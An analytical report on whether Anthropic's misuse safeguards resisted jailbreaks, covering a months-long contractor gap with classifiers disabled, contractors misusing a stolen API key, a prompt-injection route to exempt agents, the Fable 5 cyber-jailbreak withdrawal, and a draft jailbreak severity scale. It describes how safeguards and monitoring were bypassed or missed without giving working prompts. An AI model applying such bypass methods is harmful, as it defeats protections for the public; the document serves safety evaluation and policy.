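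A jailbreak is only one step towards a biological attack, so one jailbreak is not necessarily too many, even if one attack is. Someone who wants to build the weapon has to learn of the jailbreak while it works, get enough help from it, and then succeed in the laboratory. If the person needs help for months, most jailbreaks will stop working too soon, and the availability reading is reasonable. If one conversation is enough, nearly every project in the earlier example could get the help it needed. The publicity reading would then be closer to the truth, because the harm would depend much more on whether a jailbreak became public than on how long it lasted.

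Anthropic has already relied on the assumption that misuse requires sustained help when judging a real failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic discounted the risk from the contractors' access partly because most of their conversations were short. That is reassuring about projects that need months of guidance, but much less so about someone who needed a single missing fact, the case where Anthropic is least confident of its safeguards.

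The acceptable share of days should also depend on the model and the number of people trying to misuse it. Every attacker can use a public jailbreak, so ten times as many attackers means roughly ten times the risk from the same five days. A more capable model also gives each attacker more help per day. With Claude Opus 4, every participant in the two-day planning trial still made critical errors, which is a fair reason to tolerate some access. In February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 was its most capable model, Anthropic repeated the original forecast without adjusting it for the newer model's abilities. A limit of one day in seven that was acceptable in 2025 could be too generous for a model whose users make fewer of those errors.

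### Does the jailbreak have to be universal?

Every reading except the misuse reading concerns universal jailbreaks, and some critics think this focus is a mistake. Mowshowitz has repeatedly objected to it, arguing that an attacker may be stuck at a single bottleneck. A jailbreak that reliably gets answers to one kind of question would be enough for that attacker, even if it worked badly on other questions.

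Narrow jailbreaks are also harder to eliminate. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that testers found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's January 2026 classifiers but still found non-universal ones. An attacker can combine several of these, as two of the winning teams in Anthropic's public challenge did.

Whether a jailbreak counts as universal also depends on Anthropic's definition. In 2025 a universal jailbreak had to work for most questions in a domain, but in the 2026 tests it had to answer all eight questions. The one "high-risk vulnerability" that testers found in the final system answered six or seven, so it was universal by the earlier definition, although its answers may have lacked the detail needed to make it highly effective. The two definitions would therefore give different counts of how often universal jailbreaks are available.

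Anthropic's reply is that universal jailbreaks take priority. *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* says they "pose the greatest risk of enabling real-world harm". When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it said it was specifically trying to prevent Claude from assisting with extended, end-to-end weapons work. A universal jailbreak makes that work much easier, because the attacker only has to find it once and can then use it for almost every question. An attacker using narrow jailbreaks has to find another one whenever the project moves to a new topic, and each search takes time and risks detection.

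This reply is good if the attacker is the beginner Anthropic has in mind, but weaker if the attacker is a trained scientist with one problem left to solve, or a group that includes a skilled jailbreaker. It also justifies giving universal jailbreaks priority, but not using a test that ignores all other jailbreaks. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks, which would let it treat one that gets answers to six of eight questions as nearly as serious as one that gets answers to all eight.

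## Did Anthropic's safeguards meet the standard after launch?

In February 2026, nine months after it launched its new classifier guards, Anthropic reported that it knew of no public universal jailbreak for them. In August it disclosed that for that entire period the guards had not run on the traffic of about 50,000 contractors. This gap in coverage is a separate issue from how hard the guards are to beat, which the February report addressed.

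### Nine months without a public jailbreak

Anthropic could find anything an attacker could find with an internet search, and it also pays threat-intelligence companies to search the open and dark web. It found none, which is fairly strong evidence that there were few.

Nine months without a public jailbreak also supports the forecast that such jailbreaks would be available on no more than 10–20 per cent of days. If they appear at random and at a constant rate, we can be 95 per cent confident from this record that the rate is no higher than about four a year. Even at four a year, jailbreaks would be available on no more than 20 per cent of days if Anthropic fixed each one in about 18 days.

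It is less certain that Anthropic can work that fast. In February it said that the jailbreaks it learned of privately, through its bug bounty and outside red-teaming, "took longer to remediate than we had hoped". It had fixed all but the most recent, but didn't say how long the repairs took. It promised to return to the subject in its next Risk Report. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's review of that report, doesn't give repair times either.

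The evidence about secret jailbreaks is much weaker, as Anthropic acknowledges. Its threat-intelligence companies found none in the private spaces they tried to enter, but Anthropic could not tell whether there were none to find or the searchers had failed to get in. If three jailbreaks were circulating, searchers with a 95 per cent chance of spotting each would miss all three about once in 8,000 times, while searchers with a 20 per cent chance would miss all three about half the time.

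Anthropic had planned another way to find secret jailbreaks. In May 2025, it listed "more powerful offline classifiers" among the measures it was using to meet the standard. These examine conversations afterwards, and Anthropic thought they might reveal which jailbreaks people were using. It later gave this work a low priority, so an attacker who found a jailbreak and told nobody was more likely to go unnoticed. That makes the lack of known cases less reassuring.

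Anthropic has since partly returned to its earlier approach. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models so that it can connect requests over time. Anthropic says it caught several attacks through compromised accounts or API keys (codes that give software access to a model) only by looking across many requests. Keeping the data disadvantages customers who had chosen to have Anthropic keep none of theirs.

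### What the testers found

Since launch, an average of more than 100 people a month have actively taken part in the bug bounty, in which they try to get answers to eight harmful biology questions. US and UK government testers also designed universal jailbreaks tailored to Anthropic's specific defences, and Anthropic then adjusted its filters to cover the blind spots they exposed. The testers reported these jailbreaks privately, so they don't add to the days of public exposure.

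The discoveries so far suggest that there are more jailbreaks to find. Mowshowitz observes that AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. This matters because the overlap between two groups' discoveries gives a rough idea of how many remain. If the bounty hunters find six jailbreaks and AISI finds eight, with two in common, then AISI has found a third of the hunters' jailbreaks and probably about a third of all that exist. The total would then be about 24, twice the 12 that the two groups know of. If they had five in common, the total would be about ten, and they would already know of nine.

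This method assumes, not quite correctly, that the groups search independently and that every jailbreak is equally easy to find. Outsiders would still learn more from the overlap than from a count of reported jailbreaks, but Anthropic published neither in February.

Anthropic also wants its own red team to become better at finding jailbreaks than all its bounty participants combined. Anthropic would then depend less on outsiders being willing to report what they find.

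### How 50,000 people went without guards

None of these testers could have discovered the contractor gap, because the safeguards they attacked were switched on. The contractors worked on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where people rate a model's answers or converse with it. The Next Web reports that a software setting intended only for internal use stopped the classifiers from blocking any traffic on these platforms. The same setting stopped the system from recording what the classifiers flagged, so nothing reached a reviewer. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with these safeguards, until April 2026, and affected about 133 million exchanges.

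Anthropic relied on outside vendors to vet the contractors. It admits that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", meaning people who want to make non-novel weapons, and that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job with one of them. The vast majority of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the model, so an attacker among them could have asked about almost anything.

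Anthropic was much more careful with the exemptions it granted deliberately. In November 2025 it stopped exempting large organisations as a whole and began exempting only the employees who could show a need. Outside classified government networks, it exempted little more than 10,000 people, about a fifth of the number who had unguarded access by accident.

One of Anthropic's routine checks might have caught the mistake. Anthropic regularly sent the same test prompts to Claude on its own systems and on Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, to confirm that the guards blocked the same content everywhere. The check evidently did not cover the feedback platforms, which Anthropic later said it had not considered "a risk surface".

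Anthropic had also promised to look for this kind of failure. The seven things it said in May 2025 that it would monitor included whether each product still had its safeguards and whether they worked equally well across products. But the contractors had never had working safeguards, so there was no sudden change to notice. To find the failure, someone would have had to list every route to the model and test each one.

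### What the review could detect

Anthropic then used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, to search every message people sent during the gap for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, and 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus a random sample of 30 red-teaming conversations. They found a few that could have had both legitimate and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

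This is decent evidence that no ordinary contractor openly asked for help with a weapon. It is weaker evidence about red-teamers, and Anthropic says an attacker could have got in by taking a red-teaming job. If staff read 30 of the 378 red-teaming conversations and found no misuse, as many as 34 of the 378 could still have been misuse, at 95 per cent confidence. Even reading all 378 might not settle the question, because a red-teamer's job is to ask for dangerous information, and a malicious one could produce much the same conversations as an honest one.

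Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because the conversations were mostly short. But a person can get sustained help through many short conversations, and the 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges, an average of about 2,700 each, or eight a day for eleven months. Most of these were presumably assigned work. Each contractor's total questions about dangerous biology would be a better measure than conversation length.

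### Does the gap count as a failure?

Anthropic's rule was that an outage of its output classifiers counts as worse than an available universal jailbreak, and it expected outages to be rare. Applied literally to the contractors, the rule means the safeguards fell far short of the standard, because the contractors' classifiers were off every day for eleven months and the forecast allowed for at most one day in five.

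Anthropic's best defence is that the forecast was about the public. Anyone can use a jailbreak they find online, but to use this gap an attacker had to be hired by one of Anthropic's vendors and then notice that the safeguards were missing. One way to account for this is to multiply the share of days the gap was open by the share of would-be attackers who had access. By that measure, the gap alone would reach the forecast's upper limit only if a fifth of would-be attackers worked for those vendors, which is hard to believe.

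Anthropic can also point out that its rule applies only when a model answers harmful questions, and that its review found no clear case of an attacker getting help. The models of the time were also limited, as the critical errors in the Opus 4 planning trial showed.

These points make it likely that the gap added little risk, but they don't show that Anthropic met the standard. The contractors' main remaining obstacle was Claude's training to refuse harmful requests. Public jailbreaks that overcome such training are common, so a contractor might have needed only an internet search to find one. Anthropic had defined its goal in contrast to that situation.

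Because of the gap, Anthropic also fell short of the criterion for trusted users in version 2.2, which applied for about nine of the eleven months. That criterion allowed Anthropic to give people a less guarded model if it vetted them and used other controls that gave equivalent assurance. Anthropic had not vetted the contractors, and the flag had disabled one of the main controls that could have compensated for the missing guards. The later finding that nobody seems to have misused their access does not show that Anthropic had equivalent assurance at the time. On the public evidence, Anthropic probably met its own interpretation of the standard for ordinary customers but not for the contractors.

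### The stolen access and the time before discovery

The other failure on the feedback platforms involved far fewer people but a more capable model. A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. This access remained available for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Claude Mythos Preview, which ran without biological classifiers.

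Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026. It contained the problem within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. The contractors did not obtain model weights or customer data, and Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that they probably weren't working on biological weapons. He would worry far more about distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train another model.

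Anthropic responded very quickly once it knew, but almost all of the exposure came before that. The same is true of the larger gap, which went unnoticed for most of a year. Anthropic's estimate that it can often adjust a classifier in one to ten days covers only the repair. Calculating exposure from repair times alone therefore underestimates it, and for these two incidents by a very large amount.

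An attacker might also use an exempt user's access without stealing a key, through prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page. If the agent is exempt from the classifier guards, it might follow those instructions and do dangerous biological work. Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that an attacker would get significant help this way. It argues that anyone able to hijack agents reliably would already have a strong financial motive to use them for ordinary computing work, and nobody is known to have succeeded on a large scale. This argument is sensible for mass hijacking, but a weapons developer might need only one suitable agent.

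### The corrected risk rating

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from non-novel chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". In August it retroactively changed that rating to "low" because the original assessment had left out the feedback platforms. It also raised its current rating for the risk of misaligned AI from "very low" to "low", which Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes to recent cybersecurity incidents.

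The change of label is a poor measure of the size of the error. Mowshowitz doubts that "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions, and he considers "low, but not negligible" a reasonable description of the biological risk for now. The more serious problem is that Anthropic had concluded in its February report that its case was strong enough to meet its own recommendation for the industry. An outside reviewer who checked every argument in the report could have agreed, because it did not mention the contractors' platforms. Finding the mistake would have required access to Anthropic's systems and a reason to look there.

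Anthropic now believes there is "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Mowshowitz thinks this is exactly the right thing to worry about, and other incidents in the August report support the concern. For example, Anthropic found that filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of its training data had been misconfigured for several generations of models. That failure was unrelated to weapons, but it also involved a control that people believed was working.

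The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Anthropic's record may therefore look worse than other companies' partly because Anthropic discloses more. Anthropic says it published these failures partly to prompt other developers to check for the same gaps.

### The biological cases of September 2026

The September 2026 threat intelligence report covers five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported weapons development, according to the physician Céline Gounder in *Anthropic report* (2026). One user asked for help making a virus more harmful, according to WDBO. Anthropic says it blocked the scientists (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026).

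Scientists sometimes make viruses more harmful to study them, so research that could support a weapon is not necessarily an attempt to build one. Gounder treats weak federal rules on these virus experiments as part of the problem. She also stresses that Anthropic stepped in voluntarily and that no law would have required it to.

The cases are an imperfect test of the standard, which was mainly designed to stop beginners rather than scientists. The misuse in the wider report also involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which did not all have the same protection. In February, Anthropic still kept Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, without the classifier guards. If a scientist got help from one of those two models, the guards did not fail, though Anthropic might have to reconsider which models need them.

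The five cases show that Anthropic can sometimes detect suspicious work by trained people, but not how often it misses such work, because the people it misses don't appear in the report. The cases also slightly weaken the argument that the risk is low because capable attackers are rare, since they show that people with relevant training take sensitive projects to Claude. However, the cases are ambiguous and don't prove that any of these scientists wanted a weapon.

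### Stronger models and blocked research

A gap like the contractors' would be more dangerous with Anthropic's newer models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic says it thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It judges that the model falls short of its threshold for novel weapons, but says this is much less clear than it was for earlier models. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5 but broader classifier coverage, so Anthropic relies on safeguards to keep those abilities from the public.

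Fable 5, which Anthropic had to withdraw for a time in June 2026, launched with much broader biology restrictions than it has now. The August update removed about 85 per cent of the original biology fallbacks to a weaker model, so by Anthropic's own later judgement most of them were avoidable. The avoidable fallbacks gave students and medical researchers worse answers to questions that Anthropic now thinks the stronger model can safely handle.

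The standard does not measure how often safeguards block legitimate users. A company could pass more easily by blocking all of biology, but it would lose much of the benefit of having a capable model. Narrower safeguards are better for legitimate users, but they have to separate dangerous questions from similar harmless ones more precisely, which gives attackers more opportunities to disguise what they want.

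Earlier test results may not apply to the narrower guards. For example, the reassuring result of the first human trial came from a prototype that refused too many ordinary requests to be sold. Anthropic says it generally runs a dedicated bug bounty before it deploys a significant change to its classifiers. For Fable 5, a new bug bounty would be better evidence than test results from the stricter version.

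## Is a narrow jailbreak enough to withdraw a model?

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, three days after its launch, because a jailbreak had got past the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. Those safeguards were never part of the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, which in practice covered only CBRN weapons, and Anthropic had already dropped the words "robust to persistent attempts" from its policy. So the case isn't evidence of whether Anthropic complied with the standard. But it did raise the question behind that phrase of how much a single breach matters, and the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to answer it.

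### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, together with the less guarded Mythos 5. Only a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme, received Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's safeguards had to keep those abilities from the public. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards.

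Testers inside and outside the company, including AISI's, spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards before launch. None found a universal jailbreak, but AISI made partial progress toward one. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models following abrupt export* (2026) quotes a post in which Davies said AISI's red team had a jailbreak for single questions "within a few hours of access". After two more days of work, the jailbreak sometimes let an AI agent take several steps of malicious action.

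Researchers at Amazon then reported a way past the safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. SiliconANGLE, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about it. David Sacks, a co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, wrote that the White House asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to patch Fable 5 or withdraw it, and that Amodei declined.

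On the evening of Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they were, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict an AI model.

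On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, describes the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass.

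Anthropic later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model it tested could also write the same exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had considered too weak to need ASL-3 safeguards.

Officials published much less. Anthropic says the order gave no detailed explanation of the security concern and that the company had received only "verbal evidence" of the jailbreak. CNAS reports that the administration attributed the finding to a "highly credible trusted partner". When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. None of these statements describes what an attacker could have done with the jailbreak.

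Officials could have made a better public argument for the order. Fable 5 has all of Mythos 5's abilities, so a gap in its safeguards could expose some that no other public model has. Amazon's researchers had found a gap within days, nobody yet knew its extent, and by Sacks's account the model's developer would neither close it nor take the model down. A suspension is expensive, but the government can reverse it, unlike an attack on a hospital or a bank.

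Anthropic's tests address only part of this argument. They show that weaker models could find the flaws in Amazon's report, but any competent model would find those flaws if they were simple. Officials needed to know whether the same prompts would get Fable 5 to find flaws that only a Mythos-level model can find. Anthropic says the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but it doesn't describe trying the prompts on harder code.

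Some outside specialists sided with Anthropic. The software developer Willison (2026) quoted an assessment that the prompts "worked because they were defensive requests", and that nobody could remove the ability to answer them without making the model worse at fixing bugs. A defender must find a flaw before fixing it, and often must trigger it to check the fix. Willison himself blamed non-technical decision-makers who had heard for months that models able to "craft cyber attacks" are uniquely dangerous. According to Willison, Anthropic had shown the jailbreak report to Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, who said Anthropic was not paying her.

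A safeguard can't block this kind of work without also blocking defensive requests. The work can still be harmful, because an attacker can give the model someone else's code and make the same request. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues more generally that limited jailbreaks are still dangerous when aimed at high-risk subjects. CNAS, writing while Fable 5 was still offline, considered the jailbreak's severity unresolved.

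### Would the same rule stop every release?

Anthropic objected more broadly that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government treated every company this way. It says every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a security newsletter article, reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, proved in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof shows that a successful prompt exists, though not how long it would take to find or what it would unlock. This is also a good reason to reject a rule that demands perfection, but it doesn't help choose between less demanding rules.

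The government could also apply a strict rule only to models whose abilities, without safeguards, go well beyond what is already available. Most releases would then go ahead as before. Anthropic's warning is right about a universal rule, but officials may have meant this narrower one.

The order was poorly matched to the jailbreak. It restricted access by nationality, so an American criminal could have kept using the technique even if Anthropic had been able to check passports. It also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass, and the government allowed that model back before Fable 5. Officials seem to have cared at least as much about who had access as about how well the safeguards worked. The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies lost access overnight.

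Other evidence suggests that Fable 5 was one of the better-guarded models. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports the cost of reliably getting four models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. An attacker could break the safeguards on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300, but those on Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. FAR.AI published these results in late July, after Anthropic had strengthened Fable 5's safeguards, so the June version might have done worse.

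### What the fix changed

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and Anthropic says the other cases may yield information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user is notified and the request goes to Opus 4.8.

The 1 per cent figure applies only to "the specific technique", and Anthropic doesn't give one for variations on it. In the earlier experiments by Peng and colleagues, retraining reduced the success of repeat attacks far more than that of altered ones, so a persistent attacker would probably do better than 1 per cent.

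Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say by how much. Programmers make such requests all day, so even a small increase could affect many people.

It is also unclear how much the fix protects anyone. Opus 4.8, which answers in Fable 5's place, is one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic is right that the technique exposed nothing more, the new classifier does little to hinder attackers and makes the model less useful to programmers. The fix is worthwhile mainly if the technique could have found flaws that are harder to find, a possibility Anthropic considered unsupported.

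### The safety margin and the three grades of jailbreak

Part of the disagreement comes from how Anthropic sets its classifiers. A classifier that blocked only clearly harmful requests would miss some harmful ones that look innocent, so Anthropic also blocks a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the "safety margin". For Fable 5, it made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch, knowing that this would frustrate users.

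Anthropic uses the margin to sort jailbreaks into three grades:

- **Minor:** the jailbreak gets answers that the classifier should have blocked, but only to requests inside the margin or, in some cases, to ambiguous ones.
- **Narrow harmful:** it unblocks a specific behaviour that is actually harmful. Anthropic usually considers these low to moderate in severity, because the attacker can do only one thing with them.
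- **Universal:** it unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviour.

A large margin makes the number of jailbreaks a misleading measure of safety. Suppose two developers each block the same 40 kinds of harmful task. As a margin, the first also blocks 10 harmless kinds, and the second also blocks 60. If a tester unblocks one kind at random, it will be harmless 20 per cent of the time for the first developer and 60 per cent for the second. The second developer may well receive more jailbreak reports while protecting the public better. If a government withdrew models after any bypass, it would encourage developers to shrink their margins.

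But the developer also decides where the margin ends. On 30 June Anthropic graded every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by then as minor. That grade is reasonable for finding simple vulnerabilities, which Anthropic's guide to the classifiers lists as "low-risk dual use". It is less obviously right for the exploit demonstration, because the same guide lists exploit development as "high-risk dual use", which Anthropic expects to block until it can limit access to people it trusts. The harm was probably small if Haiku 4.5 could do the same, but Anthropic judged the demonstration by how much it added to what other tools could already do, rather than by the category of the request.

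AISI's result is harder to classify as minor. Davies wrote of "malicious responses" and malicious actions by an agent, which sounds more serious than routine debugging. Anthropic may have fixed that jailbreak before launch, or may have been referring only to jailbreaks reported after launch. CNAS notes that Anthropic itself disclosed the AISI finding in the documentation it published with the model.

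### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. It has five levels: CJS-0 (no real severity), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

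The rating depends on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools can already do as much | The model works at an expert's level or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
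| Ease of weaponization | The effort and skill needed to turn the known technique into an attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The rater first scores a jailbreak's capability gain. If that score is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 regardless of the other axes. Otherwise, the sum of the four scores gives a provisional level.

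The rater can then raise that level but can't lower it. Anthropic gives three example reasons to raise it: the jailbreak has produced an especially dangerous output, nobody can fix it soon, or it becomes much worse when combined with other unfixed jailbreaks. The rule against lowering the level stops a developer from explaining away an inconvenient score. However, a developer that wanted a low rating could still choose low scores at the start, and a zero for capability gain would end the process immediately.

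Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a widely used logging tool, which became public in December 2021. If someone jailbreaks a model today and it finds Log4Shell, the capability gain is zero because every scanner already detects the flaw, so the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The rating would be the same even if the jailbreak worked on the first try and anyone could find it online.

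Suppose the same thing had happened in December 2021, when, in Anthropic's example, no other tool or model could find the flaw. The capability gain would be well above zero, so the rater would have to consider the other axes. If the technique found only this one flaw, it would score zero for breadth, and if a trusted tester kept it secret, it would also score zero for discoverability. The total might be modest, but Anthropic allows the rater to raise it for a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow.

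A narrow jailbreak can be severe under Anthropic's own scale, so calling the Amazon jailbreak narrow was not enough to show that it was minor. The more important claim was that weaker models could do the same. If that is true, the jailbreak is CJS-0 and withdrawing the model for it was a serious overreaction. If the prompts also worked on harder code, the jailbreak could score highly for ease of weaponization, because the prompts were simple requests, and for discoverability, because Anthropic had described the basic idea in public. The published evidence favours Anthropic's view, but it would be much stronger with tests on harder code.

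### What a severity level leaves undecided

The scale improves on "robust to persistent attempts" by separating an attacker's expertise in hacking, which affects capability gain, from their skill with AI models, which affects ease of weaponization. It also gives a jailbreak that a tester reports privately a lower score than an equally effective public one, which fits the view that a jailbreak matters more when attackers can get it.

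But the scale rates individual jailbreaks, whereas the old standard applied to the safeguards as a whole. If each level were five times as serious as the one below, ten unfixed CJS-2 jailbreaks would be twice as serious as one CJS-3. Raters can raise a level when jailbreaks combine, but the scale otherwise has no way to add them up. Anthropic doesn't say how many jailbreaks at each level are acceptable or how long they may stay unfixed.

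The scale also has no level at which Anthropic would withdraw a model. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity. Its example of such a jailbreak is one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, which is very late to begin mitigating. It hasn't set deadlines for the lower levels.

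The discoverability score may also understate the danger from a persistent attacker. A technique that takes months of specialist work scores zero, but the attacker Anthropic assumes in the weapons standard has up to a year. The low score makes sense for criminals looking for an easy opportunity, but less sense for a well-funded group with one target.

CNAS proposed a different set of axes four days before the controls ended. Two of them, universality and the danger of the unlocked content, resemble Anthropic's. The third, diffusion, is how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique. The fourth, depth, is whether a jailbreak works for one question, a conversation or a long task carried out by an agent. Anthropic has no separate axis for depth, although AISI's work on Fable 5 progressed in this way, from single questions to several steps of action.

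CNAS also wants the government to do the rating. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variations on it and test it on other companies' models. The government would then choose a response to match the risk, ranging from a patch to identity checks to cutting off public access. If this process had existed in June, officials could have independently checked Anthropic's claim about weaker models. They might also have found out, before acting, whether the technique worked on harder code.

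Resilient Cyber argues, based on two decades of experience with CVSS, that any severity score describes a flaw in isolation, but the danger depends on where the flaw is. A jailbroken customer-service chatbot can do much less damage than a jailbroken agent that controls a company's live systems. Resilient Cyber notes that the US government recently stopped using CVSS scores to decide how quickly its agencies must fix software, and adopted a method that considers this context. It expects that most organisations using a jailbreak scale won't assess the context themselves.

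The draft has since spread beyond Anthropic and its partners. On 10 November, Ferreira reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (2026) that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style system for rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match three of Anthropic's four axes. The system is still a proposal, and no government has said it will use it to decide whether a model stays available.

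Resilient Cyber had warned in the summer that a scale owned by the companies it applies to would lack credibility, and suggested moving the work to an independent body such as OWASP, a software security non-profit. Resilient Cyber's author helped found OWASP's own scoring project for AI. The Frontier Model Forum does not solve that problem. Its *The AI Security Landscape* lists the Forum's six members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

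## How do other developers and public bodies set the same test?

Twelve AI companies published frameworks for managing catastrophic risk after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). New laws increasingly use these frameworks to hold the companies to account, so it matters whether outsiders can tell when a company breaks its own rules.

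Four of Anthropic's competitors have frameworks that cover misuse safeguards: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (last revised April 2026), and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which covers the Grok models.

Two public documents deal with the same problem. The EU's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. The chapter applies only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* advises developers on how to test safeguards and present the results.

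None of the six documents uses the phrase "robust to persistent attempts". The table compares how each one handles the choices the phrase leaves open.

| Rule | Which attacker? | How much effort? | What counts as a breach? | How long may it last? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | For known biological and chemical weapons, a "novice" with a basic technical background | No amount; "success per resources" is a possible measure | Safeguards do not "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | No limit; time to patch is a possible measure | The chief executive or a delegate; the board may reverse the decision |
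| Google | For weapons, "low to medium resourced actors" | No amount | Remaining risk is above an "acceptable level" | No limit | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Meta | "Competent, incentivized adversaries" | State-of-the-art techniques, but no amount of time or money | Remaining risk is above "moderate or lower"; example limits on harmful answers | No limit | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |
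| xAI | "Malicious actors" of unspecified skill | No amount | Risk is not "acceptable" | No limit | No named person or body |
| *Safety and Security Chapter* | Left to the developer | No amount; measures must often be "at least the state of the art" | Risk is not acceptable | No limit on repair; deadlines for reporting serious incidents | The developer, which reports to the EU's AI Office |
| AI Security Institute | The developer should say | The developer should state its assumptions | Safeguards miss the developer's own stated requirements | No limit; regular reassessment | The developer, preferably with outside review |

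### The attacker each rule assumes

OpenAI and Google describe the attacker mainly by scientific background or resources, as Anthropic did in its CBRN-3 threshold. Meta is the only one of the four companies to describe how good the attacker is at getting past safeguards. If a model is available only through Meta's own systems, Meta assumes attackers have ordinary access but use the most effective known jailbreaks, manual and automated. If Meta publishes the weights or lets customers fine-tune the model, it also assumes attackers can retrain the model.

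Meta's description specifies a competent adversary, while Anthropic's standard never set a level of jailbreaking skill. But Meta doesn't say how long the adversary keeps trying, so an afternoon of testing and six months of testing could both satisfy its description.

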